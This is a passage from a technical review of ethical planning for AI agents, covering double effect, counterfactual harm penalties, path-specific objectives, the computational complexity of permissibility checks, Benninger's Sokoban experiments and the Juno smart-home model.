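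Dennis and colleagues also used formal verification, in which a program checks every case in a model. They confirmed that the agent always chose the least unethical plan, whatever combination of concerns the plans violated. They also confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available.

These checks are valuable, but they need each plan's violations as input. In both task A and task B, the alarm violates a concern about hurting people, so it gets the same rank. The designer could add a concern about using harm as a means, but a separate test would have to establish that the alarm violates it only in task B. Lindner and colleagues similarly criticize the method for not distinguishing causing harm from using it as a means.

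*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2021) lets designers write ethical rules that express preferences among morally relevant features of a plan. The method translates these rules into soft goals, which a planner tries to achieve but may give up. This is practical because standard planning languages already support soft goals. But whether a plan achieves a soft goal depends on the plan's history, so the same soft goals give the alarm the same score in both tasks unless someone first adds simulated runs to the state.

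*Principles2Plan* (2025), a later version of this approach, uses a language model to draft the rules. The user supplies a planning problem and some broad principles, and the model proposes rules with positive or negative features, such as dishonesty. The user edits the rules and adjusts their importance. The model then writes them as code, which the user reviews before the system converts it into action costs for an ordinary planner. A language model might infer from the description of task B that the resident leaves because of the pain, and propose a rule against the alarm. The model would then be doing the causal analysis informally, and the user would have to catch any mistakes, since the planner only adds up costs.

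#### Values that cover the whole run

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write values as formulas in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood when someone blocks its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, such as sounding the horn near an operating theatre. Its second is never to annoy anyone, followed by its own goals of arriving and of arriving without delay.

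The robot compares plans on the most important value first and considers the next one only if they tie. Here it asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank the robot's goals above the value of not being annoying. The robot then sounds the horn, except near an operating theatre.

Temporal values can also cover harm that a plan repairs before it ends. The robot that locked up the pharmacist would violate the value "never hold anyone captive", even though it later released her. The method also makes choices easy to explain, because the ranking of one plan above another can always be traced to a single value or set of values.

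A formula is true or false of a history, so plans with the same history get the same rank. In the hospital model, the horn has two separate effects, clearing the way and annoying the person. If the person moved only because they were annoyed, the annoyance would be a means, but the ranking would stay the same.

#### Blame

Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), go beyond a single history by adding blame. They consider several agents who don't know each other's plans, and define two kinds of blame for violating a value:

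- **Passive blame**: for some choice of plans by the others, the agent's plan leads to a violation that a different plan of its own would have prevented.
- **Active blame**: everyone together could have satisfied the value, but once the agent follows its plan, the others can't prevent the violation.

For example, several agents want someone to empty a bin. An optimistic agent judges each plan by its best possible outcome. Since someone else might empty the bin, it rates emptying the bin and doing nothing equally. Blame distinguishes the two plans, because an agent that does nothing is passively to blame if the bin stays full.

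Another example is a childcare robot that should not take toys from anyone. A pessimistic robot has no reason to obey this rule, because in the worst case one of the children will violate it anyway. But the robot is to blame for a violation only if it takes a toy itself. Blame therefore depends on who caused the violation, which the list of satisfied values doesn't show.

Blame still doesn't distinguish task A from task B. If the value is that nobody's ears should hurt, the robot is to blame for setting off the alarm in both tasks, because it could have done nothing. With only one agent, both kinds of blame are essentially the Asimovian principle, applied to values instead of harmful facts. They are based on comparing whole plans that agents could carry out, and every plan the robot has produces either both the light and the pain or neither.

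*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends ethical planning to actions with uncertain results and moral theories that disagree. Double effect largely ignores these problems. The paper uses Sven-Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, in which a decision-maker imagines looking back on a choice from its possible outcomes. Its test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. However, someone looking back on the alarm would see a difference between tasks A and B only if they already knew why the resident left.

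### Penalizing harm that would not have happened

Other researchers have changed the agent's objective so that it depends on a causal model. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. In their first example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

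| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed by it, who would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A reward for recovery gives both treatments the same score, although doctors prefer the first. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the amount by which the default action would have left the person better off, or zero if it would not have. They average this over what might have happened to that person under the default. An agent then maximizes:

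V = U − λh

Here U is the person's utility, h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues agree that a designer could get this result without counterfactuals, by penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. They then prove that such a fix can't be reliable. They call an objective strictly harmful if maximizing it can lead an agent to choose an action when another would cause less harm and be at least as good overall. Any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will become strictly harmful under some change in how actions lead to outcomes, provided there are at least two actions besides the default and the person's preferences depend enough on outcomes.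 This is true even if the agent retrains after the change.

The treatments illustrate the idea behind the theorem. Suppose new versions of the drugs swap their effects, so that treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 kills nobody. Both still have a recovery rate of 80%, so the outcome data look the same as before. As with tasks A and B, the causes have changed but the reward has not, so the extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 now pushes the agent towards treatment 1, the drug that kills.

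Risk aversion doesn't solve the problem. In another example, Alice invests $80, with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies her investment, and any losses, by 20. A risk-averse assistant may cancel the investment, and it never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variation in her returns. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers her expected return, because it doesn't try to prevent losses that the market would have caused anyway.

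Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. According to the model, a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

"Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms would have been milder without the drug, so it doesn't include side effects such as nausea. Trials alone can't verify estimates of this harm, because they show how different groups respond to different doses, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The estimated reduction in harm therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would fare in each case.

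This approach separates harm that the agent causes from harm that would have happened anyway, but unlike double effect, it doesn't separate means from side effects. In both alarm tasks, the resident ends up with a total of 4, compared with 0 if the robot had done nothing. The harm is therefore zero in both, and the robot sets off the alarm. If the designer counted only the pain in her ears, the harm would be 1 in both.

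Recent work extends the idea to systems that make many decisions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, subtracting from each outcome a penalty for how often the action does harm compared with a reference action. One motivating example is surgery for patients with early-stage disease, some of whom would have had a better quality of life with a less invasive treatment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm using an AI system's own internal model. In cases where a baseline decision had a harmless result, it considers what that model predicts would have happened under a different decision. This definition is useful for predicting what a system will avoid, but a system with a mistaken model could cause a lot of harm while predicting none.

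### Removing the benefit of a harmful means

The closest equivalent of the ban on harmful means comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call parts of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a suitable reward for them and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing them. Someone's political beliefs are an example. A system that recommends articles might earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, and few designers would want to specify which tastes it should encourage. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the system's incentive to change those tastes.

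To score an action, the program works out what the delicate variables would have been under a default action. It then calculates the reward as if they had those values, while everything else responds to the real action. The agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate variables.

Suppose that in the alarm tasks h is delicate and the default action is to do nothing. The program then calculates the reward as if the resident's ears were fine. In task A she still leaves because of the light, and the alarm scores 5. In task B she stays, so the alarm scores 0, the same as doing nothing.

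| Score for setting off the alarm | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the final state | 4 | 4 |
| Utility minus counterfactual harm | 4 | 4 |
| Path-specific objective, with h delicate | 5 | 0 |
| Sum without benefits that depend on harm | 4 | −1 |

The path-specific objective separates the tasks because it contains a version of the deletion test, but it leaves out the harm's negative value. If the harm had a value of −10, the alarm in task A would total −5 and double effect would forbid it, while the path-specific score would still be 5. The objective accounts for harm used as a means but not for side effects, so a designer would need another rule for those. The score in the last row includes the harm's negative value and excludes only the benefits that depend on the harm.

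Farquhar and colleagues interpret their method as creating an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate variables. Ward and colleagues support this interpretation by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path in the causal graph leads from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. The path-specific objective cuts every path from the decision to the delicate variables.

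Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route. They point out that in such a simple case, a penalty for barging would have worked just as well.

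In a second version, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. It then took the short route, since the person was no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues see this as sensible adaptation, but it also shows how the objective differs from a test of whole plans. Such a test would count barging and then taking the short route as using the person's fall as a means, whereas the agent decides one step at a time and chooses the short route only after the person has fallen.

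Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on simulated recommendation systems with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated the users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do serious damage, and they know of no general way to prove that.

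A designer also usually can't measure the path-specific effect by experiment once its influence extends beyond a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore either calculate it in a simulator, where they can set the delicate variables by hand, or approximate it by assuming that those variables stay constant or change in a typical way.

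## The computational cost of checking and finding permissible plans

A path-specific objective compares each action with a single default, and in experiments it added little to the training time. Tests for whole plans can take far more computation, because they compare a plan with every version of it that lacks some of its actions or effects. Lindner and colleagues worked out how the computation required grows for each of their six principles. Their results cover validation, which means deciding whether a principle permits a finished plan. Finding a permissible plan from scratch is a separate, harder problem.

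### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how fast the work a program needs to answer them grows with the size of the input, measured on the hardest input of each size. The easiest class here is P, the "polynomial" questions, for which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

The class co-NP contains the questions for which a "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Whether the do-no-harm principle permits a plan is one such question. The proof of a "no" consists of one harm and a set of actions whose omission would prevent it, and the program can check it by rerunning the plan once without those actions. Nobody knows a comparably short proof for every "yes", because it would have to show that no combination of omissions prevents any of the harms. In the related class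 NP, "yes" answers have short proofs. For instance, a completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution.

PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. It includes P, NP and co-NP. A question is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in the class.

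Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in late November, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that whether P equals NP was still an open question and that most computer scientists think it does not. If P did equal NP, every co-NP problem would also be in P. The do-no-harm test could then be run in polynomial time, though it might still be too slow to use.

| Principle | What would show that a plan is impermissible | Checking a given plan |
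|---|---|---|
| No bad actions | an action with a negative value | polynomial |
| Do-no-harm | actions to leave out so that a final harm disappears | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | occurrences of a harmful effect to delete so that a goal fails | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | the same, or a failure of one of the other four conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | a reachable state with a higher value | PSPACE-complete |
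| Asimovian | any sequence of actions that avoids a final harm | PSPACE-complete |

The rule in the top row is the first condition of double effect, and Lindner and colleagues call it the deontological principle. Checking it takes little computation because the program only reads the label on each action, and whoever wrote the labels has already made the moral judgments.

Other analyses have reached different results. Stenseke and Balkenius's *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* cites a 2005 paper by Reynolds, which found that deontology and consequentialism both take exponential time in the worst case. The disagreement may be mostly about terminology, since "deontology" can refer to computations as different as looking up a label and working out whether everyone could follow a rule.

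### Why the causal tests cost less than maximizing utility

The utilitarian principle is in the hardest class because it permits a plan only if no reachable state scores higher than the plan's final state. Scoring the final state takes one run of the plan and one sum, but the program must also determine whether the agent could have reached a better state. A plan that reaches one may have nothing in common with the given plan, and it may be too long to serve as a quick proof that the given plan is impermissible. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

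This problem does not arise for the causal tests. They involve only the given plan with something removed, so the evidence against a plan is never longer than the plan itself.

The utilitarian test is in PSPACE because the program can step through the alternative plan one action at a time, storing only the current state. To show that the test is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, Lindner and colleagues start with an arbitrary planning task and add two facts, g1 and g2, which are false at first and worth 1 each when true. Everything else is worth 0. One new action can make g1 true at any time. Another can make g2 true, but only after the agent has reached the original goal. The new goal is g1, and the plan to judge consists of the single action that achieves it.

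This one-step plan scores 1. It is permissible unless the agent could score 2, which would require solving the original task. A fast way to check whether this plan is permissible would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any planning task has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

The proof for the Asimovian principle is similar. It uses a model in which the absence of the goal counts as a harm, and the question is whether the agent may do nothing. If the goal is false at the start, doing nothing is permissible exactly when the original task has no solution. One sentence of the published proof reverses this condition, but the result still holds because PSPACE is closed under complement, meaning that swapping a problem's "yes" and "no" answers keeps it in PSPACE.

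The causal tests take less computation because they check less, not because causes are easier to compute than utilities. The plan version of double effect omits the traditional clause that an agent who could achieve the good without the harm must do so. To see how this clause would affect the difficulty of the test, we can add to any planning task a shortcut that achieves a new goal worth 2 but also causes a permanent harm worth −1. The only other way to achieve the new goal is to solve the original task. The shortcut passes all five conditions, since the harm is a side effect and the total utility is 1. With the extra clause, it is permissible only if the original task has no solution. A double-effect test that included the clause would therefore be at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

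If the utilitarian principle compared a plan only with alternatives up to some polynomial length, a better alternative would be a short proof that the plan is impermissible, and the test would drop into co-NP, like the tests for the causal principles. The same is true of the Asimovian principle.

### A logic puzzle inside a plan

The proof that do-no-harm is co-NP-complete uses 3SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is made of clauses, each containing three statements joined by "or", such as "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Lindner and colleagues turn each formula into a plan that fails the do-no-harm test exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast test for plans would also give a fast method for 3SAT.

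A smaller formula, with two statements in each clause, is enough to show how this works. Let the clauses be "x or y" and "not x or not y", which are both true when exactly one of x and y is true. The planning task has six variables, x, y, c1, c2, b and g, all false at first. The goal is to make g true. The only fact with a moral value is b=false, a harm worth −1. The plan has six actions:

1. X makes x true.
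2. Y makes y true.
3. C1 makes c1 true if x or y is true.
4. C2 makes c2 true if x or y is false.
5. G makes g true, and also makes b true if c1 and c2 are both true.
6. B makes b false.

The full plan ends with the harm because B comes last. To avoid the harm, the program must leave out B and have G make b true, which means finding a solution to the formula. The program can make a variable false by leaving out the action that would make it true.

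| Actions left out | x | y | c1 | c2 | b at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | true | true | false | false (harm) |
| B | true | true | true | false | false (harm) |
| X | false | true | true | true | false (harm) |
| B and X | false | true | true | true | true (no harm) |
| B, X and Y | false | false | false | true | false (harm) |

Leaving out B and X removes the harm, so the plan is impermissible. No single omission would have shown this. Adding the clauses "x or not y" and "not x or y", which require x and y to be equal, leaves the formula with no solution, so the plan passes. A program that tries combinations one by one has to go through all of them to establish this, and each extra variable doubles their number.

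In the published construction, G makes b false instead of true. As written, b could never become true, every run would end in harm, and every plan of this kind would pass regardless of the formula. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the explanation that follows makes sense only if G can remove the harm. Lindner and colleagues' 2018 workshop version has the same error. The proof works if G makes b true.

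For do-no-instrumental-harm, Lindner and colleagues only sketch the argument. The program deletes effects instead of actions, and exogenous events turn the remaining effects into values for the variables. The result carries over to double effect once the goal has a value of 2, which satisfies the conditions requiring a good goal and a positive total. The program can check every condition in polynomial time except the ban on harmful means.

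### Where the cost comes from

A single but-for check takes only one rerun, but a plan of n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try. If each rerun took a millionth of a second, trying them all would take about one second for a plan of 20 actions, nearly 13 days for 40, and about 36,500 years for 60.

Many plans don't need this. A sensible program would first leave out every action at once, so that only the exogenous events happen. If any of the final harms is missing from that run, the plan is impermissible and the program can stop. That one rerun is enough to rule out the plan of the cleaning robot that let the cat out.

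The full search therefore matters only for harms that would exist even if the agent did nothing, either because they were present at the start or because events outside the agent's actions cause them. The 3SAT construction relies on such a harm, since b is false from the start. Some of the verdicts that are hardest to defend also involve such harms, such as the one against the player in the Sokoban puzzle, whose shortened plan would have stopped a train crash by luck. A modeller could instead compare each plan only with doing nothing, which takes one rerun, but this test would also permit the lifeguard to throw the drowning man back into the water.

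For do-no-instrumental-harm, the number of combinations depends on how many actions in the plan can produce the same harmful fact, because the program deletes one such fact at a time. If two actions in a 60-step plan can injure the same man, there are three combinations to try for that injury. In the footbridge case there is one. The number becomes very large only if a plan produces the same harm many times, as in the sketched proof, where the harmful effect has to recur about once for every variable in the formula.

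Double effect and do-no-harm are thus in the same complexity class, but double effect should usually take much less computation to check. It would lose part of that advantage if the program also deleted effects from exogenous events, because the harmful effects of those events would then count too. The program would have to delete them to catch the hospital robot that poisons a man's tea.

### Finding a permissible plan

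Deciding whether a planning task has a permissible plan is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any plan, which is PSPACE-complete. This is because ordinary planning is a special case of finding a permissible plan. If every action and fact has a value of 0, no plan can end in harm, so do-no-harm permits every plan. For double effect, the modeller can give one goal fact a value of 1 and leave the rest at 0, and every plan then meets the five conditions.

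Finding a permissible plan may be even harder. A plan can be exponentially long, and the number of its shortened versions is exponential in that length. Instead of listing these versions, a program can track the set of states they would have reached and update it after each action. But that set may contain a large share of all possible states, and a task with 50 true-or-false variables has more than a quadrillion states.

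Finding a permissible plan becomes easier if the modeller sets a polynomial limit on the plan's length. The problem is then to guess a plan and check, in co-NP, that no combination of omissions shows that it is impermissible. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than either NP or co-NP.

With the same limit, a program that maximizes utility can check whether any plan scores at least 10, then at least 15, and so on until it finds the best score. Each check is an NP problem with no second search inside it. So the causal tests take less computation than maximizing utility when judging a given plan, but maximizing utility may take less when the program has to find the plan itself.

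Grandi and colleagues also analysed the complexity of several problems for their moral planning agents. Those agents rank plans by the values that the plans' histories satisfy, so the results don't establish the complexity of a test that deletes effects.

### Benninger's experiment with Sokoban

Benninger built a planner that finds do-no-harm plans and measured how long it took. He started with A*, a standard search method that builds up partial plans and always extends the most promising one. A* ranks each partial plan by its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. Benninger added a moral penalty:

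f = g + w × m + h

Here g is the cost so far, h is the estimate and w is the weight of the penalty. To calculate m, the program tries every shortened version of the partial plan and counts how many of the current harms each version would have avoided. The highest count is m. The penalty delays a partial plan but never rules it out, because a later action might repair the harm. When the search reaches the goal, the program tests the finished plan in full and continues searching if the plan fails.

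The method will eventually find a permissible plan if there is one, but not necessarily the shortest. Benninger compared five versions with ordinary A*:

- **Full penalty** reruns all the shortened plans from the beginning at every step of the search.
- **Early stop** does the same but stops at the first avoidable harm.
- **Running list** stores the states that the shortened plans have reached and extends each of them by one action.
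- **Harm count** adds up the harms in the current state without asking what caused them.
- **Final check** uses no moral guidance and tests only finished plans.

He tested them on four puzzles in his version of Sokoban. The player had to keep crates off the track when a train was due and avoid killing a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square.

| Puzzle | The moral difficulty | Cost of A*'s plan | Cost of the permissible plan |
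|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a crate has to cross the track before a train comes at step 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | a cat is in the way, and a train crash at step 6 is unavoidable | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | avoiding the cat requires a long detour | 5 | 22 |
| 4 | as in puzzle 3, with an unavoidable crash at step 1 | 5 | 22 |

Every move counted equally, and avoiding harm took two extra moves in the first two puzzles and 17 in the others. Ordinary A* returned a plan that let the train crash in puzzle 1 and plans that killed the cat in the rest. The other versions found the permissible plan whenever they finished within the one-hour limit.

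Benninger ran each version twice, once with the FF heuristic, a widely used method of estimating the remaining distance to the goal, and once with practically no estimate. The times below are in seconds, with the FF run first.

| Search | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A* | 0.006 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.001 |
| Full penalty | 0.429 / 0.571 | 0.767 / 4.400 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
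| Early stop | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.679 / 3.523 | 0.254 / 0.321 | over 3,600 |
| Running list | 5.217 / 9.314 | 0.312 / 8.143 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Harm count | 0.011 / 0.008 | 0.039 / 0.037 | 0.213 / 0.168 | 775 / 744 |
| Final check | 0.010 / 0.002 | 0.040 / 0.035 | 0.629 / 0.216 | 809 / 851 |

Puzzles 3 and 4 both have a permissible plan of 22 steps, but the final check took less than a second on puzzle 3 and about 14 minutes on puzzle 4. In puzzle 3, the permissible plan ends without any harm, so there is nothing to test. In puzzle 4, the train has crashed, and the program has to go through all 4,194,304 subsets of the 22 actions to show that the player's actions did not cause the crash. Each additional step doubles the number of subsets, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more steps in the same time.

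Almost all of this work was avoidable. The crash happened at step 1, so at most one of the player's actions could have affected it, and a program that used this fact would have needed only one rerun. The theorem does not rule out such shortcuts. Benninger suggested merging shortened plans that end in the same state, which would also have reduced the work.

The final check performed well because impermissible plans are easy to reject. In puzzle 4, it examined 5,619 finished plans with the FF heuristic and 4,674 without it. All but the last were impermissible, and the program usually rejected them on the first rerun, in which no action was taken and the cat survived. Only the permissible plan needed the full set of reruns.

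Most of the guided searches, by contrast, also tested unfinished plans. Many of these were permissible, and for each one the search had to check every combination. Even a search that never took a wrong turn would have had to check 8,388,606 combinations to reach a 22-step plan, and a real search takes thousands of wrong turns. The running list avoided repeating old steps, but it couldn't stop early, and it did the work even when the current state contained no harm.

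Unlike the other guided searches, the one using the harm count needed no reruns until the end, and the count guided it fairly well. On puzzle 4 with the FF heuristic, it explored 2,112 states, compared with 10,656 for the final check. The count wrongly attributed the train crash to the player, but it did so in almost every state, so the error didn't affect the ranking. Exploring fewer states saved only a little time, presumably because both versions spent most of their time testing the last plan.

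The FF heuristic helped less than one might expect because it does not account for harm, so it always rated the route over the cat as a very good shortcut. After the program rejected one such plan, the search could return the same plan with a pause added just before the cat died.

These are four small puzzles from a student project. The planner ran on the version of the game that Benninger regarded as faulty, because the planning software took 32.9 seconds to translate a tiny example of the reworded version, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original. He expected guided search to do relatively better under principles that don't automatically permit doing nothing, and gave do-no-instrumental-harm as an example. That seems doubtful where only one or two actions produce each harm, since testing the finished plans would then take little computation anyway.

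Stenseke and Balkenius later measured another way to save time, which is to store rules instead of comparing actions at every decision. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose consequences were worth between −40 and 40, and counted the steps that three simple algorithms needed over 300 decisions. One tried every action and then compared all the known results at each decision. Another settled for the first action with a good enough result, which was faster but led to worse outcomes. The third also compared every action, but stored the best one as a rule for that situation, and achieved the same results as the full comparison in about a twentieth of the steps.

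A planner could store its verdicts in the same way, and could then instantly look up a permission that took 14 minutes to establish. But the situations in this experiment never changed. When situations do change, a stored verdict can go out of date, as can a penalty in a reward.

### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, draws the much wider conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He surveys problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and finds that most are intractable, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them exactly, assuming that P and NP differ. Some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case even with unlimited time.

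Stenseke's introductory example is a salad bar. If ingredients that are good separately can taste awful together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are over a billion, which would take about 34 years at one per second. He applies the same reasoning to a consequentialist who can ask an oracle how good the outcome of any set of actions would be. With four possible actions, this agent needs 15 answers, or 64 if the order of the actions matters. With ten, it needs 1,023, or 9,864,100 if order matters.

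The argument is sound for a machine that must always find the exact best answer, however the problem is arranged. But it relies on the assumption that evaluating one option reveals nothing about the others, and most real problems have more structure. For example, a robot that knows which actions can affect a train doesn't have to consider the other 21 actions.

Stenseke acknowledges several of these limits. Intractability hardly matters if the input stays small, and for many hard problems, the running time explodes only with one feature of the input, not with its overall size. Double effect fits this description well, because the number of reruns explodes with the number of times a plan produces the same harm but otherwise grows only polynomially with the length of the plan.

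Stenseke also considers approximate solutions, which often take much less computation. He sets them aside partly because someone would have to decide how far from the best is acceptable, and an approximation might achieve a value of 50 where 100 was possible. This is a reasonable objection when the goal is to maximize utility, but double effect only requires a plan that meets its conditions. Stenseke replies that a threshold of permissibility can itself be treated as the exact target. He is right about validation, because the test still has to be correct in every case. But an agent searching for a plan can skip any candidate that would take too much computation to check and try a simpler one.

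A planning task has a finite number of states, so a program with enough time can always determine whether a plan is permissible. "Impossible" is therefore also too strong a word for the planning results on their own. The undecidable problems in Stenseke's survey have other sources, such as reasoning in unrestricted first-order logic, which was the difficulty Govindarajulu and Bringsjord faced with their theorem prover. A designer can avoid these problems by using only finite planning tasks.

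The worst-case results establish that a planner with a deadline will sometimes run out of time, and someone has to decide in advance what it should do then. An unfinished search that has found no avoidable harm does not prove that there is none, so a cautious program would treat an unfinished check as a prohibition. Under do-no-harm, the agent can always fall back on doing nothing, which that principle permits. Double effect does not guarantee that doing nothing is permissible. A bystander at the switch who followed the cautious rule and ran out of time would leave the lever alone, and the five would die because the check was not finished.

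## Where causal models, moral values and probabilities come from

Every test described so far requires someone to specify what each action does, which facts are bad and what the agent is trying to achieve. If this description is wrong, a program can check every combination of actions correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Even a small error in how a planner stores a single move can cause this.

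### One move stored as many actions

In one of Benninger's Sokoban puzzles, the do-no-harm verdict on a train crash depended on how he had written the player's moves, because of a routine step in planning software. People usually write planning problems in PDDL, a standard language in which a general action such as "move" has blanks for the direction, starting square and destination. Before searching for a plan, the planner fills in the blanks in every possible way, which produces a separate action for each pair of neighbouring squares.

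This causes no problems in ordinary planning, because a player who moves from square 2 to square 3 has always reached square 2 first. But when the do-no-harm test leaves out an early step, the later moves no longer apply. The program therefore never simulates the run in which the player pushes the crate off the track, and it permits the plan.

The pushes had a second fault: Benninger's game used one action for pushing a crate onto a goal square and another for pushing it anywhere else. If the program leaves out the second step instead of the first, the player ends up right below the crate on the track. A push upwards would move the crate off the track, but the plan contains the goal-square push, which doesn't apply there. Benninger had to merge the two pushes into one action, as well as remove the squares from the names of the moves.

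With both changes, the planner found a permissible plan of five moves. The player steps right, pushes the crate off the track, walks around it and pushes that same crate onto the goal.

The new wording made Benninger's planning software very slow, but another planner took about 0.008 seconds with either wording, so the fault was in his software. He also suggested keeping the old wording and having the program detect, during a rerun, that two stored actions are the same move. Someone would then have to write a rule for when two actions are the same, and that rule would determine what the player "would have done" in each rerun.

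### The smart home that would not evacuate

Juno is an agent that repeatedly senses its surroundings, updates its model, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible and carries one out. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that values can depend on the situation. For example, people want to be able to see in the evening, but not while they are asleep.

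Juno handles this with contexts. A context is a condition, such as "night", with a list of changes that apply while it holds. These can alter moral values, goals, background facts, and who benefits or suffers from what. They can't alter the equations, so if a situation affects what causes what, the modeller has to build that into the equations in advance.

Juno also partly automates the listing of goals. Kant's rule needs a list of goals for each action, and Dennis and colleagues found that users struggled to write these lists because they had to trace long causal chains. In Juno, the user lists goals for the whole system, and Juno assigns a goal to an action if the action is a but-for cause of that goal. This makes it harder to omit a goal from one action's list, though a user can still omit it from the system's list.

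The smart home that would not evacuate at night was a real problem that arose while the team was developing Juno. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives a simplified version of the model:

- LightsOn := TurnOnLights
- CanSee := LightsOn or Daylight
- PeopleLeave := Evacuate and CanSee
- PeopleSafe := PeopleLeave or not Danger

The developers assigned −1 to having the lights on because the lights use electricity, and this made the light a bad means to everyone's safety. They had not fully grasped the conditions of double effect when they wrote the model. They point out that each line looks reasonable, so residents could have approved the model without noticing the problem. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing, which is a bad default during a fire.

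The team couldn't agree on a solution at first, but now leans towards adding a separate consequence, ElectricityUsed := LightsOn, and moving the −1 there. If the program then deletes the use of electricity, people can still see, so the harm is a side effect, although real lamps need electricity to shine. Separating the man's fall from his death excused the push from the footbridge in the same way, but here the separation gives the answer everybody wants.

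Moving the −1 isn't quite enough for the model as printed. The only intended result of evacuating is that people leave the house, which has no positive value of its own, so the agent intends nothing good. Read literally, double effect would forbid evacuating even in daylight until someone added safety to the intended results. In a version on Dennis's slides, leaving the house has a value of −1, which makes it a bad means to safety and so also rules out evacuating at noon.

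Contexts can solve some of this. In Juno's later model, leaving the house is slightly bad by default but neutral if there is a fire. A similar rule could make the lights neutral during a fire without changing the equations.

Dennis and colleagues also used formal verification to check what the agent would do under every combination and sequence of contexts. They proved that it always tries to evacuate if it believes there is a fire. The proof covers an agent that follows the utilitarian principle and one that follows Kant's rule and uses the utilitarian principle to choose among the permitted actions, but it doesn't cover double effect. On the model above, the same check would fail and return a fire at night as the counterexample. That would have been very useful to the developers, but such a check finds only failures someone has thought to look for.

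People can also disagree about the values without anyone making a mistake. In a case from Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a smart home can switch on a video game to keep a child quiet shortly before Christmas. The model says that playing is bad for the child. Each of three principles selects a different action:

- **Utilitarian**: switch on the game. The mother will watch her favourite television show, which has a higher value than wrapping presents.
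- **Kant's rule**: switch on the game and remind the mother to wrap the presents, which benefits the child.
- **Double effect**: do nothing, because the other options use something bad for the child as a means.

In the later Juno model, evening games are good for children and have no negative value. This removes the objection under double effect, so whoever writes the household's screen-time rule also decides what double effect permits.

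### Ethical rules drafted by a language model

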